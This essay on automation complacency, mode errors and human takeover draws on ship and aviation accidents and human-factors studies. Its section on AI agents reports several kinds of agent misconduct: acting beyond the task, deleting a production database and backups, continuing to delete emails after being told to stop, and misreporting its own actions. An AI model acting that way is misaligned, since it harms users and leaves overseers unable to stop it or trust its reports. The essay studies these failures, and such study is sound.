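The NTSB thought the officers may have considered a second source of position unnecessary because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. It had failed before, usually for a few minutes at a time. During those failures the map on the radar screen jumped about and the position alarm usually sounded, so the officers learned that a bad GPS position was easy to notice. They began to rely on the alarm instead of reading the receiver's status. In 1980 Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry had called this habit "primary/backup inversion", because people come to treat the backup warning as their main source of information.

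Their experience was also less relevant than it seemed, because the cruise line had moved the antenna in February 1995 to reduce the interruptions, and the new arrangement was only about four months old. The NTSB could not determine why the cable had come loose, but found that it ran across the roof of the bridge, where someone could trip over it.

Comparing the GPS with Loran-C would have taken very little time, and the ship was approaching shoals that the official sailing guide called "one of the most dangerous parts of the coast", so Moray and Inagaki's objection is a weak defence here. But complacency doesn't explain everything. The second officer gave the master a false report, and the NTSB also blamed the equipment's design and the company's training.

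STN Atlas warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing "a faultlessly functioning system", and suggested automating the supervision as the next stage. The position alarm was already a form of automated supervision, and it failed because it depended on the same readings as the system it was supervising.

### How organisations add to the risk

STN Atlas offered classroom and simulator training at extra cost. Majesty Cruise Line did not buy the training, and no international rule required it to. The second officer learned the system on the job in three weeks while doing his other duties, and nobody tested him on it. He learned by watching other officers and using the equipment in routine conditions, so he probably had very little practice dealing with malfunctions.

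A company that skips training sees the saving immediately, but it also loses some safety margin, which doesn't appear in the accounts until something goes wrong. Office automation can follow a similar pattern. Vu and colleagues cite companies that reported cutting costs by 50% or saving 3,000 hours of work a month with software that automates office tasks. They also cite research suggesting that such software becomes hard to maintain later, partly because people have lost the knowledge to do it.

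By the 1990s, the shipping industry was developing standards for ships with only one person on watch, which would save the cost of a lookout. After a hundred uneventful voyages, a company using such ships could report that it had saved money without any loss. On the Royal Majesty, the lookouts were the ones who saw the red lights and the white water, although their warnings did no good.

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how many small decisions like these can add up. Managers try to cut costs and workers try to save effort, and both tend to move the work closer to the point where accidents happen. Nobody knows exactly where that point is, and each step that doesn't cause an accident looks like an improvement. The idea has spread beyond the industries Rasmussen studied. In *The Operations Gradient* (2014), Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, recommended a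 lecture based on it to people who build or maintain complex systems.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way a group comes to accept departures from its own standards when they cause no harm. She studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Seals in the booster rockets had been damaged on earlier flights, but those shuttles had returned safely, and NASA came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. None of those flights had launched in weather as cold as Challenger's.

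The same thing can happen in a single day. Aerossurance describes a team of British track workers who walked back from a job in May 2015 without having the line closed to trains. Nothing happened, so they assumed they could do the same after lunch, and had a near miss.

People get used to skipping checks on automation particularly easily, because the machine's work is usually fine. Suppose one AI-written draft in 200 contains a serious error, and an employee approves 100 drafts without really reading them. The chance that all 100 are free of serious errors is 61%. A manager who sees how quickly the work got done might ask for 200 a day. If the employee still doesn't read them, each day there is a 63% chance of approving at least one draft with a serious error.

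## What automation surprise is and how it arises

Automation surprise happens when a machine does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. It is common among people who have stopped checking the machine, but it can also happen to someone who is watching closely and has the wrong idea of what the machine will do next.

The idea came from research on airline crews in the 1980s. In work for NASA, Earl Wiener studied crews on the new computerised aircraft, and his 1989 report drew attention to the questions pilots asked about these aircraft. David Woods and Nadine Sarter later extended his list, which includes "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" In 1997 Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings used the term "automation surprises" for situations in which the automatic flight system surprises the crew by acting or not acting.

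A mode is a setting that changes how a system responds to the same input. With Caps Lock on, for example, a letter key types a capital. Someone who enters a password without noticing that Caps Lock is on has made a mode error, an input that would have been right in another mode.

Some machines also change mode without being told to, because of a sensor reading, their internal logic or how they interpret an earlier input. The GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty did this when it lost the signal from its antenna and switched to dead reckoning. After such a change, the machine is going to do something the operator doesn't expect, but nothing looks wrong yet.

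Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discovered the mismatch when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying past the point where it should have started to descend, rather than from their displays. By then, they might have little time to recover. The risk was greatest when the automation acted without an immediate instruction, gave weak feedback, and worked in ways the crew's mental model (their understanding of how it behaves) did not cover.

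### A mode error, one input at a time

Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked pilots about an aircraft that did not level off (*Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*). The example below follows their scenario, but the altitudes and exact rules are invented because aircraft differ.

In climb mode, the autopilot climbs towards the altitude the pilot has set. Shortly before reaching it, the autopilot switches to capture mode, which levels the aircraft off smoothly. If the pilot changes the set altitude during capture mode, the autopilot cancels the level-off at the old altitude but does not act on the new one, so the aircraft keeps climbing at 1,500 feet per minute.

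| Height (feet) | What happens | What the autopilot will do next | What the pilot expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | The controller clears the flight to 15,000, and the pilot sets 15,000 | Climb, then level off at 15,000 | The same |
| 14,300 | The autopilot switches to capture mode, and a label flashes on the display | Level off at 15,000 | The same |
| 14,400 | The controller changes the clearance to 14,000, and the pilot sets 14,000 | Keep climbing | Stop climbing and return to 14,000 |
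| 15,000 | The aircraft climbs through its old limit, 24 seconds later | Keep climbing | Be back at or near 14,000 |

The pilot set the altitude the controller asked for. If the controller had called when the aircraft was at 12,000 feet, the same turn of the knob would have worked. The climb would look normal for the first few seconds after the change, because an aircraft needs time to stop climbing.

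The flashing label was the pilot's best chance to notice, but it appeared just as the controller called. Pilots also cannot memorise the height at which capture begins. Mauro and colleagues explain that this height depends on the aircraft's energy, so it varies from flight to flight, and the crew cannot set it.

### Turkish Airlines Flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 with 135 people on board was approaching Amsterdam from Istanbul. Its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, read −8 feet. According to the Dutch Safety Board (2010), the automatic throttle then reduced thrust as if the aircraft were about to land.

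The throttle had switched to a mode called "retard flare", which brings the engines to idle just before touchdown. This mode normally engages below 27 feet, according to FlightGlobal's *Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 stalled as faulty altimeter triggered thrust cut*, but the aircraft was at about 2,000 feet.

The autopilot, meanwhile, was still flying the approach. Aircraft landing by instruments follow two radio beams, one marking the line of the runway and the other, the glideslope, marking the angle of descent. With the engines at idle, the autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the glideslope, and the speed fell. This masked the loss of thrust, much as the China Airlines autopilot had masked a failed engine.

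The crew also had a reason to expect low power. Air traffic control had brought them onto the runway beam only 5.5 nautical miles out, so they had to descend to the glideslope from above, which takes little thrust. The Board found that the descent "obscured" the change of mode.

The automation also surprised the crew in a smaller way. Turkish Airlines trained its pilots to make these approaches with both autopilots on, but when the crew tried to engage the left one, it did not engage and the right one disconnected. Both can run together only if the crew has tuned the landing beam's frequency and selected approach mode (AeroSafety World, 2010).

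The pilots did not respond to the falling speed until the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off just below 500 feet. Flight Safety Foundation's *Automation at Odds* describes their reactions as uncoordinated and incorrect. They applied full thrust too late, and the aircraft hit the ground about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway. Nine people died, including all three pilots, and 120 were injured.

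The Board attributed the accident to a "convergence of circumstances", including the altimeter fault, air traffic control's handling of the flight, and the crew's departures from procedure. The approach was not stable at 1,000 feet, and the crew ignored or dismissed signs that they should abandon it and climb away.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker gave more weight to the machine's role. In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009), written for the Board, he argued that 737 crews had no training, written guidance or likely experience that would have protected them from this surprise. He also criticised the manufacturer's advice after the accident, which in his view amounted to telling crews to mistrust the machine and "stare harder at it". This advice left in place a design in which one faulty instrument could start the whole sequence.

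His argument is convincing about the change of mode, since hardly any pilot would guess that a faulty altimeter could make the throttle behave as if the aircraft were landing. It explains less about what came next, because a pilot can see that the speed is too low without knowing why. A crew that abandoned the unstable approach at 1,000 feet would also have had to take control of the thrust much earlier than this crew did.

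### How often pilots are surprised

Small automation surprises are routine for airline pilots. De Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation surprise* and estimated that each pilot had about three a year. Fewer than 10% of the cases they reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as the wrong height or speed. Surprises were more frequent among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex flight modes, and during duty periods of more than eight hours.

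De Boer and Dekker (2017) report in *Models of Automation Surprise* that the median pilot in the same survey flew 28 flights a month. Three surprises a year is therefore roughly one in every 110 flights. Only one pilot reported a surprise that led to damage.

The survey questions were about the last time the pilot had said something like "What is it doing now?" This is a reasonable way to learn what pilots notice and remember, and how serious it seemed to them, but it misses surprises that nobody noticed or that the pilot has since forgotten. Pilots who volunteer for such a survey may also have had more surprises than most.

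*Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015) analysed 234 reports about surprising automation that airline crews had filed with a US safety reporting system. In 64% of them, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. Pilots were usually the first to detect the problem, but air traffic controllers were first in 63% of the cases where the aircraft strayed from its course.

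In the Dutch survey, no pilot said that a controller had discovered the surprise. Crews may be more likely to file a report when a controller has caught them off course, so the survey and report figures are not directly comparable. Still, controllers see some deviations that pilots miss, and pilots can't mention these in a survey if nobody tells them.

Pilots can also be wrong about the cause of a surprise. Mauro and colleagues gave 202 airline pilots written accounts of surprising events in which the automation had worked properly, and asked them to explain what had happened. Each pilot read about three of the five events, and 178 of the questionnaires were usable.

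| Event | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|
| After a sharp turn, the aircraft flies through the runway beam | 83% |
| The aircraft ignores a new altitude and keeps climbing | 49% |
| Just after take-off, the aircraft ignores a command to turn | 48% |
| The pilot enters a new runway, but the aircraft stays on its old heading | 29% |
| On a programmed descent, the aircraft misses its height restrictions | 21% |

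The paper's summary gives the range as 19% to 86%, but 19 and 86 are the numbers of pilots. The percentages range from 21% to 83%.

Pilots did best on the event in which the plane overshot the beam, which can also happen in manual flight if the pilot turns too late. The two hardest events depended on calculations inside the flight computer that the crew could not see. Neither flying experience nor experience with automation predicted who would do well, although fewer than 5% of the pilots said they knew only a little about automation.

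Explaining an event on paper is different from handling it in flight. A pilot who cannot explain why the aircraft does not turn just after take-off may still have learned to wait. Some of the events also may not have applied to the aircraft the pilots flew. Even so, the results suggest that pilots often rely on procedures without knowing why they work, which leaves them poorly prepared when no procedure fits.

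### Two models of surprise

Dekker's disagreement with the advice to monitor more closely is part of a larger dispute. He and De Boer used the Dutch survey to test two models of automation surprise. One was Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency and bias, which De Boer and Dekker call "normative" because it compares the attention operators paid with the attention they ought to have paid.

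The other model is based on sensemaking, the continual effort to fit what we see to what we expect. Pilots interpret the instruments using their current understanding of the flight, and may miss signs that don't fit it. When the mismatch becomes too large, they are surprised and have to find a new interpretation. In this model, the usual cause of surprise is limited knowledge of a complicated machine in an unusual situation, rather than a lapse of attention.

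De Boer and Dekker derived three pairs of predictions and compared them with what 180 pilots said about their latest surprise.

| | Normative model | Sensemaking model | Survey result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the automation afterwards | Falls considerably | Need not fall | 59% reported no change |
| Who notices the problem | An alarm or a colleague | The pilot | 89% noticed it themselves |
| Main cause | Too much trust, poor situation awareness | Lack of knowledge about the automation | 63% named a system malfunction |

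They concluded that all three results favoured sensemaking. The result on trust is probably the strongest, since only 9% of the pilots rated the reduction in their trust in the upper half of the scale. But the pilots rated this change from memory, perhaps long after the event.

The result on noticing is weaker, partly because a survey that asks people about times they were surprised will mostly collect surprises they noticed themselves. It is also doubtful that Parasuraman and Manzey's model requires an alarm or a colleague to reveal the problem. De Boer and Dekker inferred this requirement from the part of the model in which complacency grows as long as nothing contradicts it.

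Most pilots blamed a malfunction for their automation surprises, which neither model predicted. De Boer and Dekker argued that real malfunctions are rare in certified aircraft, so these pilots had probably misunderstood a system that was working. Some surely had, but when Trippe and Mauro traced the events behind the incident reports they studied, the flight automation or another technical system had apparently triggered 24% of the surprises.

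The percentages are also hard to compare because they may be shares of different totals. De Boer and Dekker report that 19% of pilots named a lack of knowledge and 12% named too much trust. Pilots could choose several reasons, and the 12% is 38 of the 315 they gave. As a share of the 180 surprises, 38 is 21%. If the 19% is a share of the surprises, as the 63% is, then pilots named the two causes about equally often.

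The survey therefore gives sensemaking some support but doesn't rule out complacency. Both could contribute to the same event. Complacency helps explain why a pilot doesn't look at the mode display, and sensemaking why a pilot who looks may not understand it.

The two models lead to different training. Under the normative model, training should make people more resistant to complacency, for example by teaching them to monitor better. Crews trained under the sensemaking model would practice with ambiguous and conflicting information so that they learn to question their first interpretation. Mauro and colleagues want pilots to learn, for each mode, what it controls, which data it uses, what its target is, and what it does when it reaches or misses that target. Knowing which altimeter the throttle was using would have helped the crew of the Turkish Airlines flight.

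Better design could prevent some surprises. Trippe and Mauro recommend displays that show the path the automation will fly, so that the pilot in the altitude example would see a line continuing upwards as soon as they turned the knob. They also suggest simplifying arrivals. Of the surprises whose cause they could trace, 140 resulted from pilots' own actions, and in 73 of those the pilots were trying to comply with an instruction from air traffic control.

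Pilots can also respond to a surprise by switching the automation off. One training manager told Woods and Sarter that the most important thing to learn is "when to click it off". But Trippe and Mauro found that crews kept using some automation during the recovery in 55% of the cases where they could tell. A surprised pilot who switches everything off gains direct control but also has much more work to do, possibly while still startled.

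### Surprised by an AI agent

AI agents now surprise people in offices and at home. Several 2026 studies describe how this happens, but none measures how often it happens across all users.

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can write files, send email and run commands on the user's own computer. None had used it before. In one task, the agent had to plan a two-day schedule. It also saved the schedule as a file, which surprised eight of the students.

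In another task, the agent emailed a professor without showing a preview. All 20 students named this as the riskiest or most confusing part, even though sending the email was part of the task. They wished the agent had asked first. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret" rather than automation surprise, because the students understood what the agent had done and mostly thought it had written the email adequately. The unexpected file is a better example of automation surprise, though it did no harm.

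Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied a larger sample in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had carried out a task, and found 6,623 instances. The agent had done work outside the task in 7.5% of these and had ignored an explicit instruction in 13.0%. These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents do either.

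The same team asked 73 experienced users to recall a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations, and only about half described a specific failure of this kind. When shown written examples, users recognised many types of failure that nobody had mentioned. How often they recalled a type was unrelated to how many had experienced it. If pilots' memories work similarly, a survey that asks about the last surprise they remember will also miss many ordinary ones. Users also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice.

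### When people try to step in

Some users set limits in advance, then discover that the limits do not hold. Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, reconstructed 30 episodes from public reports about the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI. In 17 of them, a control existed but the user could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. One user put safety rules in a project folder, where they loaded only if the agent opened files with a particular tool. The agent edited files another way, and a corrupted file reached the backups before anyone noticed.

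In three episodes, the control failed even though the user had understood it correctly. One user wrote rules forbidding Gemini CLI from deleting branches, which are separate lines of work on a program, and checked that the tool listed the rules as active. The tool still deleted a branch twice.

None of the users in the 30 episodes described noticing a problem before the agent acted, and 16 noticed only after damage had occurred. This partly reflects the sample, since someone who catches a mistake in advance has little reason to file a report. But Woods and Sarter found a similar pattern in cockpits, where crews also learned of a mismatch from its effects.

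Users fully contained the problem in six episodes and partly contained it in eight. In another eight, their attempts failed, and in the rest they did not try or the outcome is unknown. Stopping the agent could also cause trouble. One user typed "STOP" when Gemini CLI began making edits nobody had asked for. The agent stopped editing, then ran a command to undo its changes without checking whether the user had unsaved work.

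In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 incidents from two public databases. Many involved chatbots that did little on their own. In 261 incidents, the system went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. In 60, the problem was visible, but nobody had a real chance to stop it before it took effect, and 54 of these involved systems working largely by themselves. One coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

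In 42 incidents, an attempt to stop the system or hand the work to a person failed. Seventeen of these involved systems with high autonomy. In one, an OpenClaw agent kept deleting emails from the inbox of an alignment director at Meta while she repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. She had to get to her computer to end the process, and by then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

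Both databases favour incidents that made news, so the numbers don't measure how often a stop command works. They do show that an agent may not stop when told to. A chat message is another input for the agent to interpret, whereas ending the agent's process on the computer does not depend on how the agent responds.

### Where the cockpit comparison holds

Agents can have modes in the ordinary sense. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an early design with a planning mode in which the agent could read files but not change them. The agent sometimes got stuck in this mode until a person intervened. The developers removed the mode and gave planning to a sub-agent.

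Yan found a closer match to the autopilot in a "demo mode" meant for screen sharing. It silently switched off a user's permissions and automatic checks for three days, while the tool's diagnostic reported no problem. This case had every feature Woods and Sarter warned about, and the remedies from aviation would probably help. The developer could show the mode on screen, state what it changes, and warn the user when it overrides another setting.

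The comparison fails when an agent's behaviour does not come from a mode. A pilot can learn the obscure rule about altitude capture once and rely on it, but an agent's user has no complete list of modes to learn. In one of Yan's episodes, Claude Code removed files safely by moving them to the trash, then later in the same session permanently deleted five project folders when a move failed. No setting had changed in between, so the user could not have predicted the second action from the first.

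Written instructions make this harder because users often treat them as firm limits, although the model may not follow them. A permission that the software enforces either covers an action or doesn't, and people can test which. In five of Yan's episodes, people had relied on an instruction as if the software enforced it. Models may be getting better at following instructions. In Mittal and colleagues' data, complaints about agents not following instructions or plans fell from 31% of the total to 21% between January 2025 and June 2026, while complaints about agents that wasted resources or stopped at the wrong time rose.

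Pilots also train for months on one type of aircraft, while most people who use an agent have had no training. Users do have the advantage of being able to ask the agent what it has done, but its answer may be wrong. About 10% of the complaints Mittal and colleagues collected were about agents misreporting their own actions.

Someone who stops an agent may not know which files it has changed or which messages it has sent, whereas a pilot who disconnects the autopilot can usually still read the aircraft's height and speed. After an unexpected shutdown, one of the Codex users in Yan's study resumed a session and finished the work. Two restarts later, the newer conversation had disappeared and an old checkpoint had reappeared with a "Continue" button. The user did not press it, because doing so might have repeated work that had already had real effects.

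## Why taking over takes time

A pilot can disconnect an autopilot with one press of a button, but needs longer to take over the flying. Someone who resumes a task has to notice that it needs doing, understand the current situation, work out what is wrong, choose a response, carry it out, and keep correcting until the process is steady. The table shows these steps for a driver whose car has been steering itself and cannot handle some roadworks.

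| Step | What the driver has to do |
|---|---|
| Notice | Hear the alert, or see that the car is drifting |
| Orient | Look up, find the lane, and check the speed and the traffic alongside |
| Diagnose | Realise that the car is following old lane markings |
| Choose | Decide whether to brake, stop or steer into the temporary lane |
| Act | Take the wheel and steer |
| Stabilise | Correct the first movement until the car holds its lane |

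People don't always go through these steps in order. A driver may brake before knowing what is wrong, which is often sensible. If a correction doesn't work, the driver has to diagnose the problem again.

### Starting without a picture of the process

According to Bainbridge, operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. Suppose a tank is 60% full. An operator who has been running the plant all morning knows that it was 40% full an hour ago, that the outlet valve tends to stick, and that the next batch is due at noon. Someone who has just walked in sees only the current level.

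Operators who came in early had half an hour to prepare for their shift. When an automatic controller fails, the person watching it may know little more than those operators did when they arrived, but doesn't get that half hour. Bainbridge concluded that an operator who has to respond quickly can act only on minimum information. We can't infer from her observation how long orientation has to take, though, because the early arrivals were preparing for a whole shift, and someone in an emergency may need only a few of the facts.

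In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had participants do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions using stored rules. The help had five levels, from none to full automation, with advice and supervised decisions in between. After the system failed, people who had been out of the loop took longer to make decisions, and this delay was associated with low situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had stopped working through the problem and were only following it.

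That experiment also suggests that a passive monitor loses some kinds of awareness more than others. As *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) explains, a driver who only monitors may still take in basic information but understand less of it. Such a driver could see brake lights ahead without realizing that the lane is closing. The problem is hard for others to detect, because an operator who reads out every temperature correctly may still not know what the process will do next. An alarm helps people notice a failure, but they still have to understand it.

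In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) repeatedly forced people back to manual control. Thirty university students had to eliminate coloured boxes that moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They lost points for each box that reached the centre, and there were too many to eliminate them all, so they needed a strategy. The experiment compared ten levels of automation, which divided four jobs between the student and the computer: monitoring the screen, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it.

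Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation returned full control to the student three times, at random moments, for a minute each time. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times and asked the students what was happening, what it meant and what would happen next.

While the automation was working, students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped to carry it out. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) is apparently a fuller account of the same experiment. It reports that people recovered less well from automation failures when they had not been carrying out the strategy themselves. The kind of help that most improved routine performance therefore also made recovery harder.

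Taking over can use up the attention a person needs to understand the situation. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) describes an experiment by Hainley and colleagues in which 13 people flew a simulated lunar lander and switched from automatic to more manual modes. Their workload rose and their situation awareness fell as they took on more control tasks. At the busiest times they lost track of fuel, altitude and terrain. So a person who takes over every task at once may know less about the situation a few seconds later.

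### Do higher trees fall harder?

Designers face a trade-off if people recover worse when more extensive automation fails. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey found such a trade-off in their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation*. Each study compared different degrees of automation and measured how well people did on the automated task. Each also measured either performance after an unexpected failure or situation awareness before it.

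A meta-analysis found that a higher degree of automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people had less situation awareness and did worse after a failure. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, written in response to critics, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) admitted that the meta-analysis had an obvious drawback, since it lacked studies of real operators in complex, real-world settings.

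Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the effect in such settings and did not find it. Their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, revisited four studies in nuclear control-room simulators.

In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The operators were not used to automation that ran the whole plant, so the researchers expected them to fall out of the loop. Screening found 17 cases in which operators were probably out of the loop and 127 in which they were in it. After experts examined the 17 cases more closely, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

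A 1998 study raised doubts about whether anyone can measure the degree of automation in real work. Experts had developed six realistic scenarios and classified them by degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the classification by measuring how often and for how long automatic devices had acted. Depending on how they measured this, they could justify almost any classification.

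The other two studies, both from 2002, tested computerised procedures, which can guide operators through a task or carry out some of the steps for them. In the first, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on situation awareness, workload or performance after a failure. This is weak evidence that no effect exists, because the reported statistics suggest a sample of about six people, who worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. One slide describes them as mostly engineers, and another describes them as licensed operators.

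*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports what appears to be the second procedure experiment, in which licensed crews worked through realistic procedures manually or with one of three degrees of automation. Their situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. The predicted effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

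Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested the lumberjack effect, because the procedure system never failed. A valve in the simulated plant failed instead, and the crews still had the procedure system to help them deal with it. It would not be surprising if more help made a plant fault easier to manage.

They also objected that the awareness test asked operators how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the benefits of automation with its drawbacks. It had eight crews in each condition, possibly too few to reveal a real difference. The crews' own ratings of being out of the loop did follow the lumberjack pattern.

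Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They had already defended the awareness test in their slides, pointing out that it picked up differences between scenarios and had worked well in another experiment at the same laboratory.

Wickens and colleagues have the stronger argument about the valve. We can't learn how people cope with a shutdown from a study in which the system keeps working. The 2009 study may have the same limitation, since the "system failures" in which operators stepped in could have been faults in the plant rather than in the automation. But Jamieson and Skraaning are right that 18 mostly artificial studies are a poor basis for predicting what a trained crew will do.

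Expertise probably explains some of the difference. Licensed operators can infer a lot from a few displays and have colleagues to fill in the rest, unlike students who have just learned the task. Results from other complex tasks also suggest that automation doesn't always make disruptions harder to handle. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found that people reported less workload with more automation, even during disruptions, and that performance was most consistent at the highest level of automation. These results don't rule out a lumberjack effect among experts who lose automation they have relied on for years.

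### How long drivers need

Many driving simulator studies have measured takeover time directly. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies. The average time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages under different conditions ranged from less than one second to almost 20. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the alert used sound or vibration. They took longer if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road.

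Takeover times usually run until the driver's first action, such as turning the wheel or pressing the brake, but steady control comes later. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) switched off the automation in a simulator either at regular intervals or when drivers had looked away from the road for some time. Either way, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. At 120 kilometres an hour, a car travels 90 metres in 2.7 seconds and almost 1.2 kilometres in 35 seconds.

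The drivers did steer during those 35 seconds, but less steadily than they did later. That would matter much more beside a lorry than on an empty motorway. They steered more steadily when the automation switched off at regular intervals and they could expect it.

Drivers who take over quickly can also do it poorly. In *Take over! How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds acted sooner, but generally less well. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked drivers to take over when there was no emergency, and the times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Drivers evidently use some of the time they have, so the average from urgent tests is a poor guide to how long a careful takeover needs.

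Most of these drivers also knew they were in an experiment about automated cars. A driver on the road who has gone months without a takeover request might well be slower to take over.

### Startle and surprise

A sudden failure can disturb the person who has to deal with it. *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) proposes a model of how startle and surprise affect pilots. Startle is the fast, involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. A pilot who slowly realises that the fuel figures don't add up is surprised but not startled.

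In the model, pilots see and act through "frames", which are knowledge structures they have learned. A frame for an engine failure, for example, links a drop in thrust to a turn of the nose and a push on the rudder. In the sensemaking model, surprise is followed by reframing, which means adapting a frame or finding a new one. Landman and colleagues argue that stress makes this step especially difficult. A stressed pilot may therefore respond quickly with an action from the wrong frame, and then interpret new information in a way that fits that frame.

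Landman and colleagues developed the model from earlier research and used accidents to illustrate it, so its fit with those accidents is not independent evidence for it. An experiment reported in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013) supports part of the model. Pilots dealt well with abnormal events presented as they were in training, but had more trouble when similar events came unexpectedly. They had learned the responses but could not reliably tell when to use them. Landman and colleagues therefore recommend practising a variety of situations and making training less predictable.

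### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. About eight minutes before the trouble began, the captain had left the cockpit to rest, leaving two co-pilots in charge. In its final report (2012), the French accident investigator, the BEA, used the flight recorders to reconstruct what happened next.

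At 2:10:05 Universal Time, the autopilot disconnected, and the automatic thrust control soon followed. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed. The flight computers no longer had usable airspeed readings, so they also dropped the protection that normally keeps an A330 from stalling. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat said almost at once that he had the controls.

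The aircraft began to roll to the right. One co-pilot corrected the roll but also pulled the nose up, and a stall warning sounded briefly. At 2:10:16, 11 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other co-pilot correctly identified the original fault, saying that they had lost the speeds. The procedure for this fault is to fly a known nose angle and thrust setting until the pilots can trust the airspeed again.

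The crew did not apply the procedure. The aircraft climbed at up to about 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. The co-pilot on the left told the pilot flying to watch his speed and go back down. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

Forty-six seconds after the disconnection, at 2:10:51, the stall warning started again and kept sounding. To recover from a stall, a pilot has to lower the nose so that air flows smoothly over the wings again. The pilot flying applied full thrust and continued to pull the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall.

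By then, most of the airspeed readings had recovered and the fault that had made the autopilot disconnect was nearly over, but the crew had a different and much worse problem. The left-hand display had been wrong for 29 seconds and the standby instrument for 54.

The captain returned at about 2:11:42. The aircraft was soon falling at around 10,000 feet per minute, with its nose up and its wings meeting the air at an angle of more than 40 degrees. A few seconds after he came in, the stall warning stopped, having sounded for 54 seconds. The aircraft was still stalled, but the measured airspeeds had fallen so low that the computers rejected the readings the warning depended on.

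The stall warning stopped when the speed readings became invalid, which made the situation much harder to diagnose. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so he would have heard an alarm start just as he began to do the right thing. Shortly after 2:12, he said he had the impression that they were going very fast, although the aircraft's airspeed was far too low.

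The recording ends at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Everyone on board died. The BEA found that the crew never formally identified the stall.

The pilots noticed the disconnection immediately, and one of them named the cause within seconds, so a faster alert would have made little difference. They failed at the later steps. The first response created a new situation that the original diagnosis didn't explain, and nobody managed to work out what was now happening. The flight directors, guidance bars that show the pilot where to steer, also disappeared and reappeared, and at times showed a nose-up command.

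The BEA thought that startle played a major part in how the pilots handled the aircraft and in their failure to understand the situation. This is plausible for the first few seconds, when the pilot flying pulled back harder than he needed to, but the reflex passes too quickly to explain all four minutes. The pilots' frames may explain more. An A330 with its normal protections will not stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back, so someone used to those protections may not think of a stall when they are gone.

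The crew were still at least partly in the loop while the autopilot was flying. They had discussed the weather, turned slightly to avoid some of it, and warned the cabin crew about turbulence. But neither co-pilot had been trained to fly the aircraft manually at high altitude, or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and landed safely.

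### Time available and time needed

Before relying on a person to handle a failure, a designer should compare the time available with the time the person will need to bring it under control. On Flight 447, the crew had 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the start of the continuous stall warning. This would have been plenty for a practised response, but it was not enough to work out what was happening while also flying an aircraft that was climbing steeply.

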